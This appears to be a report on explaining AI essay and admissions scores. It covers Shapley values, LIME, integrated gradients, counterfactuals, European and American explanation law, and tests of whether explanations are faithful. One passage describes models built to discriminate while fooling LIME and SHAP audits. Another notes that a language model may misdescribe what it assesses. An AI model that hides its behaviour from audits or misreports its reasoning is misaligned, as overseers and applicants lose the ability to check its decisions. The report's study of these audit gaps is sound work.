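The yes/no model has no gradient, but the formula 4 + 3*G* + *E* + 2*GE* gives the same four scores and is also defined for values in between. Along the line from neither feature to both, *G* and *E* both equal α, which rises from 0 to 1. The slope for grades is 3 + 2α, which averages 4, and the slope for the essay is 1 + 2α, which averages 2. These averages equal the Shapley values, so they also add up to the difference between the baseline and the score.

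Integrated gradients and Shapley values sometimes divide credit between features differently. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a model that returns the smaller of two inputs, with inputs of 1 and 3 and a baseline of 0 for both. Integrated gradients give all the credit to the input of 1, because it alone limits the result, while Shapley values split the credit equally. The researchers concede that preferring either answer is somewhat subjective.

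Unlike LIME and Kernel SHAP, integrated gradients also require access to the model's gradients, so an admissions office that gets only scores from an outside company cannot use them.

### When the features are words or sentences

Switching off "high grades" is easy to picture. It is much less clear what it means to switch off a word.

LIME's standard version represents a text as word counts and removes a word by setting its count to zero, so removing "not" removes every "not" in the essay. This suits older classifiers that only count words. A language model also uses word order, so the analyst must choose whether to close the gap left by a removed word, fill it with a blank marker, or substitute another word. For integrated gradients, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline in which all the values representing each word are zero. They acknowledge that no real text corresponds to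 this baseline, but justify it by arguing that training tends to give unimportant words small values.

Each of these edits changes more than one thing. If an applicant wrote "I did not quit the team", deleting "not" reverses the meaning, and deleting "the" leaves a grammatical error. If the score falls, the deleted word may have mattered, or the score may have fallen only because the edit produced a damaged sentence of a kind that was rare in the model's training data.

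Essay length is also hard to attribute to individual words. The scorer that counts only words and semicolons gives a 200-word essay five points for length. Deleting any one word lowers the score by a point, so testing the words one at a time would make each of the 200 look worth a full point. Shapley values divide the five points equally, giving each word 0.025 points. That is a fair account of this scorer, but a heat map of these values would show every word in the same shade.

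Using sentences as the features keeps the grammar intact and leaves fewer pieces to test. But removing a sentence takes away its ideas, vocabulary and length at once, so the result doesn't show which of them affected the model's output.

The number of pieces also determines how much computation is needed. Exact Shapley values require a score for every combination of features, and *n* features have 2ⁿ combinations. That means four scores for the invented model, 8,192 for a predictor of student performance with 13 features, just over a million for an essay of 20 sentences, and about 10⁶⁰ for an essay of 200 words. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit at around 20 features, except for models built from decision trees, where a faster exact method exists.

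In all other cases, the analyst uses a sample of altered copies of the input. Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 copies to explain one prediction, which took under three seconds on a laptop for a model of 1,000 decision trees. Explaining one prediction from a large image network took about ten minutes. These 2016 timings matter less than the number of model runs. Virginia Tech's 58,052 applicants wrote about 232,000 essays, and explaining all of them with 5,000 copies each would require about 1.16 billion runs of the scoring model. Integrated gradients usually need 20 to 300 gradient calculations per input, or at most about 70 million for these essays. A university could also reduce the number of runs by explaining scores only when somebody asks.

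Popoola and Sheppard describe FastSHAP, which trains a second network to predict the Shapley values directly. It is quick enough for real-time use, but an applicant would be reading one model's estimate of how another works.

The user also sets a limit on how many words LIME shows. If the limit is ten, all the other words in an essay get a coefficient of zero, so an unshaded word may still have affected the score.

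Even with these problems, word attributions can show that a model relies on a crude shortcut. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to explain a classifier that separated online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94 per cent accuracy. LIME highlighted "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training examples, 99 per cent of them in the atheism class. Word attributions might also reveal that an essay scorer relies on some accident of formatting.

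### Counterfactuals as a search

A counterfactual explanation starts from the outcome the applicant wanted. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, treat the task as a search for the nearest input that would have produced it. If *x* is the original input, *c* the altered one, *y* the desired output and *d* a measure of distance, the search looks for the *c* that minimises

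λ (*f*(*c*) − *y*)² + *d*(*x*, *c*)

The first term is large when the model's output for the altered input is far from the desired output, and the second is large when the altered input is far from the original. The procedure raises λ step by step until the output is close enough to *y*.

In the example, suppose that distance is the number of features that change and that a score of 9 or more counts as a success. The applicant with high grades and a weak essay needs only a strong essay, which would raise her score from 7 to 10. The applicant with neither feature needs both, because she would reach only 7 with high grades alone and 5 with a strong essay alone.

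Counting any score of 9 or more as a success departs slightly from the formula, because its squared term penalises scores above the target as well as below it. *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations* (Mothilal, Sharma and Tan, 2019) replaces the squared term with one that stops penalising an altered input once its output is safely past the threshold.

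A counterfactual needs no baseline applicant. Anyone with access to the model can check it by scoring the altered input, which is why Mothilal and colleagues call counterfactuals always truthful about the model. But they are incomplete. An applicant who is told that a stronger essay would have got her in doesn't learn that her grades had already earned her three points.

The choice of distance measure can matter as much for counterfactuals as the choice of baseline does for attributions. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade-point average and entrance-test score, then searched for the smallest changes that would give each student an average prediction. One student had a grade-point average of 2.7 and a test score of 18.3. With ordinary squared distance, the search raised her grade-point average to 8.4, which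 is impossible. Grade points span a much smaller range than test scores, so even a large change in grades added little to the distance. When the researchers divided each change by how much that feature typically varies, the search kept her grades the same and raised her test score to 34.9.

For both Black students among the five examples, the nearest counterfactual raised the test score and changed the student's race to white. This is evidence that the model's predictions for them depended on race. The other three counterfactuals did not change race, but Wachter and colleagues warn against concluding that race was irrelevant in those cases, because a counterfactual shows only some of what a decision depends on.

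### Choosing among many counterfactuals

The invented model allows few alternatives because each feature is only yes or no. If grades and essays are instead scored from 0 to 1, the formula 4 + 3*G* + *E* + 2*GE* reaches 9 at infinitely many points. An applicant who starts at 0 on both could get in with top grades and an essay score of two-thirds, or with a top essay and a grades score of four-fifths. Under the same model, which option is nearer depends on how much effort each change is assumed to take. The first is nearer if grades and essays are equally hard to raise, and the second is nearer if grades are twice as hard to raise.

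One response is to show several options. DiCE, a method from Mothilal and colleagues, searches for a set of counterfactuals at once. It gives a higher score to sets whose options reach the desired outcome, stay close to the original and differ from one another. For two counterfactuals a distance *d* apart, the diversity term is 1 − 1/(1 + *d*)², which is zero when they are identical and approaches 1 as they move apart. A user can hold constant the features that cannot change or set a range for those that can. A clean-up step then returns slightly changed features to their original values as long as the outcome holds, so that each option changes fewer features.

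Mothilal and colleagues tested DiCE on four datasets about income, loans, credit risk and bail. Nearly all the counterfactuals it returned for their neural networks were valid, even when they asked for ten at a time. The counterfactuals were more varied than those from simpler searches, but also further from the original inputs. An applicant would have more options to choose from, but some would require larger changes.

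Searching over text is harder. *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* (2026) describes CFNOW, a method that converts text into table-like features, finds any change that flips the outcome, and then looks for a version closer to the original. For an essay, though, the nearest change may be trivial, such as one odd word swap, which would reveal a weakness in the scorer but not help the writer. Wachter and colleagues point out that the same kind of search, applied to images, finds alterations that people can barely see but that completely change the model's answer. They conclude that a counterfactual must be realistic as well as close to the original input.

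### When features move together

All these methods alter some features while holding others fixed. When features are correlated, as they often are in practice, some of the altered inputs describe combinations of features that few real people have.

Suppose half the applicants have both high grades and a strong essay, and the other half have neither. The average score is 7, and an applicant with both gets 10. Shapley values split the extra 3 points between the two features. One way to handle an absent feature is to fill it in from a randomly chosen applicant, ignoring the correlation between grades and essays. This gives grades 2 points and the essay 1. But the result depends on the model's scores for applicants with only one of the features, and the training data would have included no such applicants.

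The other way is to fill in the missing feature using only applicants who match on the known one. High grades then imply a strong essay and a score of 10, so each feature gets 1.5 points. This avoids creating unrealistic applicants, but it can give credit to a feature the model doesn't use. If a second model ignored essays and gave 10 for high grades and 4 otherwise, the essay would still get 1.5 points, while filling in at random would correctly give it zero.

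Researchers disagree about whether feature attributions should respect or ignore the correlation between features. According to Sarpong and Commey, Janzing and colleagues recommend ignoring it in almost all cases, while Aas and colleagues prefer to respect it when managing risk. Ignoring it seems better for explaining an admissions score, because the applicant wants to know how the model used her essay. Anyone reporting attributions should at least state which approach they used. Naming SHAP is not enough, because Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values in the way that respects correlation, but Kernel SHAP normally estimates them as if features were independent.

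LIME has the same difficulty because it switches features off without regard to which ones go together. A dishonest developer could exploit this. Sarpong and Commey cite work by Slack and colleagues showing that a model can discriminate on realistic inputs but not on the unrealistic combinations that LIME and Kernel SHAP generate, so that its explanations hide the discrimination. A university that buys a scorer would therefore want to test whether its explanations are faithful.

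The integrated gradients method evaluates the model along a straight line from an input with neither of two features to an applicant with both, so it never evaluates an applicant with only one. But the points along the line don't correspond to any real applicant, and with text they are mixtures of values that match no words. Each gradient also measures the effect of changing one feature while holding fixed another that usually changes with it.

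Correlations in the data can lead counterfactual methods to make poor suggestions. In the income data, DiCE started from an unmarried 22-year-old woman who had finished high school and worked 45 hours a week in a service job. According to the model, one way for her to reach the higher income bracket was to finish professional school, work 57 hours a week and get married. Mothilal and colleagues think DiCE suggested marriage because married people in the data earn more, and the search treated that correlation as if marrying would raise her income.

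They propose filtering out counterfactuals that break known rules, such as one that gives a person a higher degree and a lower age. Wachter and colleagues are less worried about treating features as independent. They argue that counterfactuals can help people spot errors in their records, and that a wrongly entered test score is independent of everything else. They also doubt that institutions could build accurate causal models and explain them to the public. This defence works for an applicant checking her file, but it is weaker for one planning her next application, because she could not write a longer essay without also changing its sentences, vocabulary and anything else the scorer measures.

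## What do applicants, instructors and administrators need, and what does the law require?

An applicant checking her file for mistakes needs a different explanation from one planning her next application. Instructors who sign off a grade and administrators who are responsible for thousands of grades also have different needs. The law recognises some of these needs, more in the European Union than in the United States, but often only when no human took a real part in the decision.

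### What applicants need

An applicant who wants to understand her score needs the reason for it in words she knows. To contest the score, she needs evidence of an error, which may not be an explanation. For example, if her essay lost points because the upload cut off its last paragraph, a copy of the text the model received would reveal the error, but a heat map of influential words would not.

*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) similarly argues that, under European law, a right to an explanation covers any evidence that helps people understand how a decision was made, not only what current explanation methods produce. An applicant might ask how often the model disagrees with human readers about essays like hers. The answer wouldn't tell her why she got a 5, but it could give her a good argument for a second reading. According to a manual from Austria's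 social affairs ministry (Sozialministerium, 2025), people often need an explanation before they can claim compensation or go to court.

To improve their applications, applicants mostly need information before the deadline, such as what readers look for, what readers ignore and how much the essay counts. A university can supply all of this without explainable AI.

### Human admissions are often opaque too

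Universities often fail to provide transparency even when only people read the essays. *Transparency in Undergraduate Admissions Essays* (Fryer, Jones and Zhang, 2025) examines the personal statement, a 4,000-character essay that British applicants sent to all their chosen universities through UCAS, the shared admissions service. Most British universities have signed a code whose first principle promises transparent admissions.

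The researchers compared survey answers from 46 admissions staff at 12 universities with the information for applicants on each course's website. The websites for 22 of the 46 courses gave no information about how important the statement was, and only seven explained it clearly. For 78 per cent of the courses, the website encouraged applicants to show transferable skills, such as teamwork, that the staff member did not assess. In 37 per cent of cases, staff looked for mitigating circumstances that the website did not mention.

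Fryer and colleagues then examined the websites of 15 universities for business or management courses. None clearly explained who reads the statement, when they read it or how much it counts, though some applicants spend more than 30 hours writing it. The University of Sussex told applicants that the statement showed how they stood out from others, while Oxford told them they did not need to stand out.

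The sample is small and leans towards prestigious universities, and the staff answered more than a year before the researchers checked the websites. The researchers also treated general writing advice as a statement of what staff assess, which probably inflates the mismatch. But that choice does not affect the count of 22 courses with no information on the statement's importance.

It would therefore be unfair to compare an AI scorer with an imaginary process in which human readers explain their decisions well. But poor explanations are easier to fix with human readers, because the university can ask them what they assess and publish the answer. A language model's answer to the same question may not accurately describe what it assesses.

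### What instructors and administrators need

Instructors need to notice when a score is wrong. Suppose a student answers a biology question correctly in unusual words and the model gives 1 mark out of 3. An explanation that lists the two points the model didn't find and shows which parts of the answer it checked lets the instructor see the mistake quickly, unlike an overall comment such as "shows partial understanding".

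The check also has to be faster than grading the work again. At two minutes per explanation, an instructor with 120 essays would spend four hours on the explanations alone.

To teach from a correct score, an instructor also needs the model's actual reason for it to correspond to something in the rubric that the student can learn. An instructor could agree with a 5 from the semicolon-counting scorer and still have nothing to teach from it.

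Administrators need evidence from the whole applicant pool about whether scores predict outcomes the university cares about, such as later grades, and whether the model is less accurate for some groups. Reading explanations one at a time is a poor way to find out, because each may look reasonable even if the model takes half a point off every essay by an English learner.

To check for such a gap, universities need data about group membership, which they may be reluctant to process. The EU's 2026 amendments to its AI Act allow organisations to use sensitive data such as ethnicity to detect bias in some circumstances. Among other conditions, synthetic or anonymised data must be inadequate for the purpose, and the organisation must delete the sensitive data afterwards.

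Administrators also have to answer for old decisions. If a vendor updates its essay-scoring model in March, the university may be unable to reproduce a score from January unless it kept the essay as submitted, the score and a record of the model version. An explanation generated after the update could describe the new model instead of the one that scored the applicant.

### Where these needs conflict

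Administrators have a reason to keep the details of a scoring model private, because applicants could use them to game it. If a university disclosed that its model rewards semicolons, for example, many applicants would add them. The strength of this reason depends on the criterion. Anyone can add punctuation in a minute, but an applicant who learns that readers look for interest in the subject has to do some reading to show it. Fear of gaming can therefore be a sign that the model rewards something it shouldn't.

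A measure that works while applicants don't know about it can stop working once they do. For example, specific vocabulary may be associated with wide reading, but only until consultants start selling word lists. Secrecy, however, favours applicants who can pay for advice, since they are likely to work out the criteria first. A reasonable compromise is to publish the criteria before the deadline and give individual reasons afterwards, although the next year's applicants will learn of those reasons.

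A short list of reasons can leave most of a decision unexplained. Suppose an essay scores three points below the average and an attribution method divides the gap equally among its 20 sentences. Each sentence accounts for 0.15 points, so a letter naming four of them would explain 0.6 points, or a fifth of the gap. An auditor would want the full list because it is more accurate, but the applicant could do little with it and might be better served by learning one change that would have altered the outcome.

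**Disclosure and test security.** An explanation of a short-answer score can give away the answer. "You did not mention osmosis" is excellent feedback, but the instructor can't reuse the question next term and has to write a new one.

**Disclosure and trade secrets.** Companies that sell scoring models have a commercial reason to keep them private. In Houston, Texas, the school district rated teachers with a company's proprietary formula for estimating their effect on pupils' test results, and the teachers could not check their scores. They were concerned about accuracy, because it is almost impossible for an outsider to find an input error in a secret calculation. In 2017 a federal judge allowed their claim of unfair procedure to go forward, and the district later settled. That case concerned public employees' jobs, so it doesn't give rejected applicants the same claim.

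### Two methods that officials published

In 2020 the British government cancelled school exams because of the pandemic. Ofqual, the exams regulator for England, asked teachers to estimate each student's grade and to rank the students in each subject. For larger classes, its algorithm then set the share of students at a school who would receive each grade:

*P* = *C* + *r*(*q* − *p*)

Here *C* is the share of the school's students in previous years who got that grade. The share predicted from earlier test results is *q* for this year's students and *p* for previous years' students, and *r* is the proportion of this year's students who had such results.

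At a school where 10 per cent of students had previously failed the subject, a class of 20 with similar earlier results would have *q* equal to *p*, and the formula would give a 10 per cent failure rate. Broadly speaking, the two students the teacher ranked lowest would fail, even if the teacher thought both deserved to pass. If the class's earlier results predicted 5 per cent failures instead of 10, and every student had a record, the formula would give 10 + (5 − 10) = 5 per cent, and one student would fail.

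Ofqual published the method in a report of more than 300 pages on the day students received their A-level results. About 39 per cent of A-level grades in England were lower than teachers' estimates. Students protested, and four days after the results Ofqual let them keep the teacher's estimate wherever it was higher.

The full account of the method came too late for students to influence it, but earlier publication might only have brought the protests forward, because Ofqual lacked a justification that students would accept. A student could get a faithful explanation of her fail, such as that her teacher ranked her 19th of 20 and a tenth of her school's earlier students had failed. She could understand this and still find it outrageous, because most of it was about other people.

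Students in France have applied to higher education through a national platform, Parcoursup, since 2018. Each programme ranks its applicants, and a central algorithm uses the rankings to send out offers. The government published the central algorithm's code in 2018, but the code did not show why a programme had ranked a student 400th. Many programmes used their own spreadsheet formulas to help produce the rankings, and the law protected those formulas as part of the admissions committees' confidential deliberations. A rejected applicant could still ask for the criteria and the reasons for her rejection.

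A student union went to court over the local formulas. In April 2020 the Constitutional Council upheld the confidentiality of the deliberations but required programmes to publish, after each round, the criteria they had used and how far they had relied on algorithms. Outsiders could already check the matching because the central code was public, but the code did not show how programmes ranked applicants, which was what mattered to most of them.

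### What European data-protection law gives applicants

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied in the EU since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects. Rejection by a university would probably count as a significant effect. *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* (2025) lists the main exceptions as explicit consent, a contract that requires the decision, and authorisation by law. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that people can still ask for human intervention, give their views and contest the result when the regulation permits such decisions.

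Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR entitles an applicant to "meaningful information about the logic involved", as well as the significance and expected consequences of the processing. The phrase "explanation of the decision" appears only in Recital 71, which is part of the introductory text. That text guides interpretation but does not create rights, so scholars argued for years about whether applicants had a right to an explanation.

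Two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice have clarified the law. In one, SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a bank a score for a woman, and the bank then refused her a loan. SCHUFA argued that only the bank had made a decision. The court held in 2023 (case C-634/21) that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank drew strongly on it.

The same reasoning could apply to a European university that bought essay scores from a company. If staff rejected nearly everyone whom the company's model scored below 5, the scoring might count as the decision, even though a person signed the letters. If staff gave the score modest weight alongside grades and references, the ruling would probably not apply.

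The other judgment, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), came in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data to reach the result. She must be able to understand the explanation, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough. The court suggested that it could be enough to tell her how far a change in her personal data would have led to a different result.

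That is close to a counterfactual explanation, and it suits a credit file with a few entries better than an essay. The words "actually applied" also matter, because a fluent paragraph of reasons should not satisfy them if those reasons did not determine the score.

The court ruled that a company claiming trade secrecy must give the disputed information to the data-protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against the applicant's. Neither disclosure to the applicant nor refusal is automatic. The authority or court can examine the formula even if the applicant is never allowed to see it.

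*Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026), which uses credit scoring as its example, objects to explanations that concentrate on the algorithm and ignore its social setting, and calls for justification. The 2020 exam grades support that objection. But a student would have struggled to challenge the justification for her grade without knowing how Ofqual had calculated it.

### Admissions and grading under the EU's AI Act

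The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, regulates AI systems according to risk. Its Annex III lists high-risk uses, and these include deciding admission, evaluating learning outcomes, choosing a student's level of education and detecting cheating in tests. The European Commission's *Education and vocational training* page gives examples of where the limits lie:

| High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|
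| Evaluating applications and transcripts to determine eligibility | Answering general questions about admission |
| Proposing grades that count towards a final evaluation | Correcting a learner's pronunciation for her own practice |
| Progress reports that teachers use when setting grades | Calculating a weighted average of existing grades |
| Monitoring students for cheating during an exam | Checking homework for plagiarism |

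Some tools, including the grade calculator, are exempt from the high-risk rules because they perform narrow or preparatory tasks. Systems that profile people cannot qualify for this exemption.

According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the draft guidelines that the Commission published in May 2026 treat human involvement as a requirement for using a high-risk system. It does not affect whether the system is classified as high-risk.

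A university could still try to claim the exemption for tools that improve work a person has already completed. The Commission's examples include a system that confirms or rejects a supervisor's suspicion of cheating. Virginia Tech describes its essay model as confirming a human score, and a European university with a similar model might claim the same exemption. The claim would be weak if the model were used as it is at Virginia Tech. There, the model scores every essay and a large gap between its score and the human score triggers another reading, so the model's score can change the outcome.

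Article 86 gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system and the decision significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must cover the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The text on the European Commission's *Article 86* page does not require the decision to be solely automated, so the right can apply even when a person makes the decision. It applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, and AlgoSoc argues that it may therefore have limited practical effect beside the GDPR. Article 86 probably adds most for applicants in the many cases where a person decides with a model's help, which the GDPR's Article 22 may not cover.

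It is less clear whether an applicant can use Article 86 today. The Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the main rules for high-risk systems in Annex III to 2 December 2027. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, attributes the delay partly to a lack of technical standards. The first harmonised standard did not appear until that month.

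The postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so by its wording it has applied since August 2026. However, the rules that define a high-risk system are in the postponed part. The amended Article 111 also exempts systems already in use before the high-risk rules begin, unless their design changes significantly after that date. Read literally, that exemption covers the whole Act, including Article 86. An applicant rejected in December 2026 may therefore have a right under Article 86 that she cannot enforce.

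The exemption is temporary for high-risk systems meant for public authorities. Their providers and users must comply by 2 August 2030, which may matter for many state universities. A private university that installed an essay scorer in 2026 and has not changed the scorer's design might remain exempt for longer.

The delay also covers Article 26(11), which will require organisations to tell people when a high-risk system makes or assists decisions about them. Until it applies, applicants may not know there is anything to ask about. The duties that would help instructors and admissions staff, such as assigning oversight to people who can interpret and override the system, are also due in December 2027. Organisations must already take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but they need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

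### What American law gives applicants

The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA) lets students inspect their education records, and colleges must respond within 45 days. But its definition of a student excludes anyone who has never attended the institution. A UNC graduate could therefore read his admissions reader's comments, while an applicant UNC had rejected would have had no such right under FERPA.

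FERPA lets an enrolled student see a model's score or comments if the college has kept them in her record. It doesn't require the college to create an explanation if none exists. She can also ask the college to correct inaccurate records, but she can't use that procedure to argue that a correctly recorded grade was too low.

Lenders face a much stricter rule. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant specific principal reasons or tell her that she can request them. Stating that she failed to reach the required score is not enough. The reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender actually considered, so the law in effect requires explanations to be faithful. According to the official commentary, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

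The commentary lets a lender choose the baseline. The lender can identify the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below either people who had just passed or all applicants. As with Shapley values, different baselines can produce different reasons for the same refusal. The lender also doesn't have to explain how a factor hurt the applicant, so "length of employment" can be enough. A student could receive specific reasons for being refused a private student loan but none for being refused admission to college.

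California's privacy regulations on automated decisions cover admission to educational programmes, and businesses that use the technology must comply from 1 January 2027. Applicants will be able to ask about the system's logic and how it produced the outcome in their case. But the rules apply only to for-profit businesses above a certain size, which excludes public universities and most private ones. They also apply only when the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making.

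Colorado's 2024 AI law was broader and covered education. It would have required a statement of the principal reasons for an adverse decision, a chance to correct the data and an appeal, with human review where feasible. It applied to systems that were a substantial factor in a decision, so having a person sign off would not have been enough to avoid it. The legislature postponed its start to 30 June 2026 while debate continued over a narrower replacement, so it is an uncertain basis for an applicant's claim.

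The U.S. House Committee on Education and Workforce has so far only asked for information. Its 7 September 2026 request to the Government Accountability Office covers admissions and institutional scholarships, as well as how colleges detect and respond to applicants' own use of AI and how well those efforts work. The committee acknowledges that applicants, students and parents worry about fair consideration, but it doesn't ask whether a rejected applicant can find out why a model gave her a low score. The request doesn't create a right to an explanation, but the answers could show Congress where no such right exists.

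### When a human in the process removes the right

| Rule | Does a human decision-maker remove the right? | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Articles 15(1)(h) and 22 | Often, if the person has real influence | In force |
| AI Act Article 86 | No, if the decision rests on a high-risk system's output | Formally applicable, but doubtful in practice before December 2027 |
| FERPA | No, but rejected applicants have no right to lose | In force |
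| California's automated-decision rules | Yes, if the person meaningfully reviews the output and can change the decision | Compliance from January 2027; most universities excluded |
| Regulation B | No | In force, for lenders only |

*Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) reports that many scholars doubt the GDPR's practical value because its provision on automated decisions covers only those that are "solely" automated. Ofqual relied on a similar distinction in 2020 when it maintained that its model did not make automated decisions, since teachers and exam-board staff took part in producing the grades. Teachers had ranked every student, but they could not stop the formula from lowering a grade.

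European data-protection authorities set a more demanding test in 2018, advising that the person reviewing a decision must have the authority and competence to change it and must consider the relevant data. A reader who scores each essay before seeing the model's score would probably pass, but someone who approves a list of rejections without opening the files would not. Those applicants would keep their rights under Article 22.

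## How can one test whether an explanation is faithful?

European data-protection law and American lending rules both call for faithful explanations in some cases, but these rules are of little use unless someone can tell a faithful explanation from one that merely sounds right. A language model is harder to check than the semicolon scorer's formula, so researchers change the text or the model and measure the effect. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, argues that no single measure is enough for all tasks. Each of the main tests can fail in a known way.

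### Deleting the words that supposedly mattered

A deletion test removes the parts of a text that an explanation calls important and measures how far the output moves. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets, used two versions. If *m*(*x*) is the model's confidence in its answer for text *x*, and *r* is the set of words that the explanation picks out, then

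comprehensiveness = *m*(*x*) − *m*(*x* without *r*)

sufficiency = *m*(*x*) − *m*(*r* alone)

A faithful explanation should have high comprehensiveness, because removing the words the model relied on should lower the model's confidence. It should have low sufficiency, because those words alone should nearly reproduce the answer. For a scoring model, *m* can be the score.

An explanation might credit the 200-word food-bank essay's score of 9 to a 40-word passage containing no semicolons. Deleting the passage lowers the score to 8, which seems to support the explanation, but deleting any other 40 words has the same effect as long as the semicolons stay. The passage mattered only for its length, and the analyst can discover this only by comparing its deletion with random deletions.

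DeYoung and colleagues made that comparison. They ranked the words in each text by importance, deleted the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent, and averaged the results. Then they did the same with random rankings. These are the figures for a model that checks claims against source texts:

| Ranking of words | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | .037 | .122 |
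| Gradients | .059 | .136 |
| LIME | .212 | .014 |
| Random | .034 | .122 |

Attention weights did practically no better than chance. LIME did far better, though perhaps partly because it computes its weights by deleting words, as the test also does.

On another dataset, made up of reports on medical trials, attention weights were far better than random rankings at picking out the passages that people had marked (.506 against .014, where 1 is perfect). Yet deleting the highly ranked words left the model's confidence almost unchanged, so the explanation was plausible but failed this test of faithfulness. The model was not very accurate, and the result may not hold for better ones.

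Deletion tests can also reject a true explanation. If a scorer awards a point for any mention of teamwork and an essay mentions it twice, deleting one mention does not change the score. Sufficiency tests have a similar problem. The semicolons earned the food-bank essay two points, but two semicolons alone would score 4, five points below the original.

### Texts unlike any the model has seen

A scoring model learns from complete essays. If a test deletes a fifth of an essay's words, the result is a text that no applicant would submit and no human reader has scored, so training did not determine how the model should treat it. As with word attributions, the damage alone may lower the score. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) describes the same problem with images, where covering patches produces "outlier-like" pictures.

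It helps to compare deleting the words an explanation highlights with deleting random words, since both damage the text, though not always equally. An explanation may highlight verbs, whose removal badly damages a sentence, while random deletion removes many articles and prepositions.

One remedy is to replace the removed part of the input with something more natural. Binder and colleagues replaced image patches with blurred copies. An analyst could replace a passage in an essay with a neutral paraphrase, but the paraphrase's vocabulary and length may also affect the score.

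Another test is to remove the supposedly important features from the training data and train a new model, which therefore learns from texts with gaps. If the features mattered, the new model should be much less accurate. According to *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026), a 2019 benchmark by Hooker and colleagues that used this procedure found many popular methods no better than random. However, the result describes the new model, which may have learned to rely on other features, and not the one that scored the applicant. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) notes that the people who need explanations often cannot access the underlying model, let alone retrain it.

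A developer could also add essays with random gaps to the original training data. Deletion would then be a fairer test, but only of a scorer trained that way.

### What an R² of .95 means for one student

With a surrogate, researchers can compare its outputs directly with those of the original model, and they often report the result as R². If *f*(*x*ᵢ) is the model's score for essay *i*, *g*(*x*ᵢ) the surrogate's score and *f̄* the model's average score, then

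R² = 1 − Σ (*f*(*x*ᵢ) − *g*(*x*ᵢ))² / Σ (*f*(*x*ᵢ) − *f̄*)²

A value of 1 means a perfect match, and 0 means the surrogate does no better than giving everyone the average score.

A high R² can make a surrogate seem more accurate than it is, because R² uses squared errors. The square root of 1 − R² gives the surrogate's typical error as a share of the spread (standard deviation) of the model's scores. At an R² of .81, this is √.19, or about 44 per cent of the spread, and at .95 it is √.05, or about 22 per cent. If the scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, the typical error is about 0.9 points at an R² of .81 and 0.4 points at .95.

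The average also doesn't show how the errors are distributed. With the same spread of 2 points, a surrogate could have an R² of .95 by being exactly right for 19 students in 20 and wrong by 2 points for the other. If the students with wrong scores were mostly English learners, the overall figure would be the same. Before sending a student an explanation based on a surrogate, an office should therefore compare the surrogate's score for her own essay with the original model's score.

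A surrogate can match a model's scores perfectly and still give the wrong reasons for them. Suppose that applicants who write 40 more words nearly always use one more semicolon. A surrogate that adds two points for every 40 words and ignores punctuation would reproduce the semicolon scorer's results almost exactly, but according to its explanation, semicolons made no difference to any applicant's score.

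Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, found a similar gap between real models. He or she trained five models on each of 24 datasets and compared their SHAP rankings for cases where all five made the same yes/no prediction. In 35.4 per cent of 93,510 comparisons, the rank correlation was below .5. Correlations averaged .676 between two models built from decision trees, but only .415 between a tree-based model and a linear one. This matters for surrogates, which are usually of a simpler type than the model they imitate. However, these models had to agree only on yes or no, so they may have differed more than a good surrogate and its original do.

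### Scrambling the model

If an explanation depends on what a model has learned, it should change when that learning is erased. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested this on methods that highlight parts of an image. They replaced the model's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output end, and recomputed the explanation after each step. In a related test, they shuffled the training labels and trained a model to memorise them.

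Plain gradients passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, which alters the gradients to give cleaner pictures, failed. Its pictures hardly changed as the weights became random, and they resembled the output of an edge detector, which traces outlines without using a model. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. A bird's shape remained visible after much of the scrambling, but the ranking of pixels, counting positive and negative effects separately, soon did not correlate with the original.

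Results for images may not hold for text. In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) scrambled a version of BERT that they had trained to classify texts as positive or negative. The median similarity between the integrated gradients before and after the scrambling was close to zero.

Passing the scrambling test proves little. Binder and colleagues showed that random noise gets an excellent score, because it never resembles the earlier explanation. Failing the test is not conclusive either, because scrambling the upper layers leaves the lower ones intact. If the lower layers ignore part of an image, a faithful explanation should ignore that part both before and after scrambling. When Binder and colleagues covered up parts of images instead, guided backpropagation clearly outperformed plain and integrated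 gradients. The choice between these two tests could therefore reverse a ranking of methods. A university that buys its scores from a company could not run the scrambling test.

### Small edits and planted features

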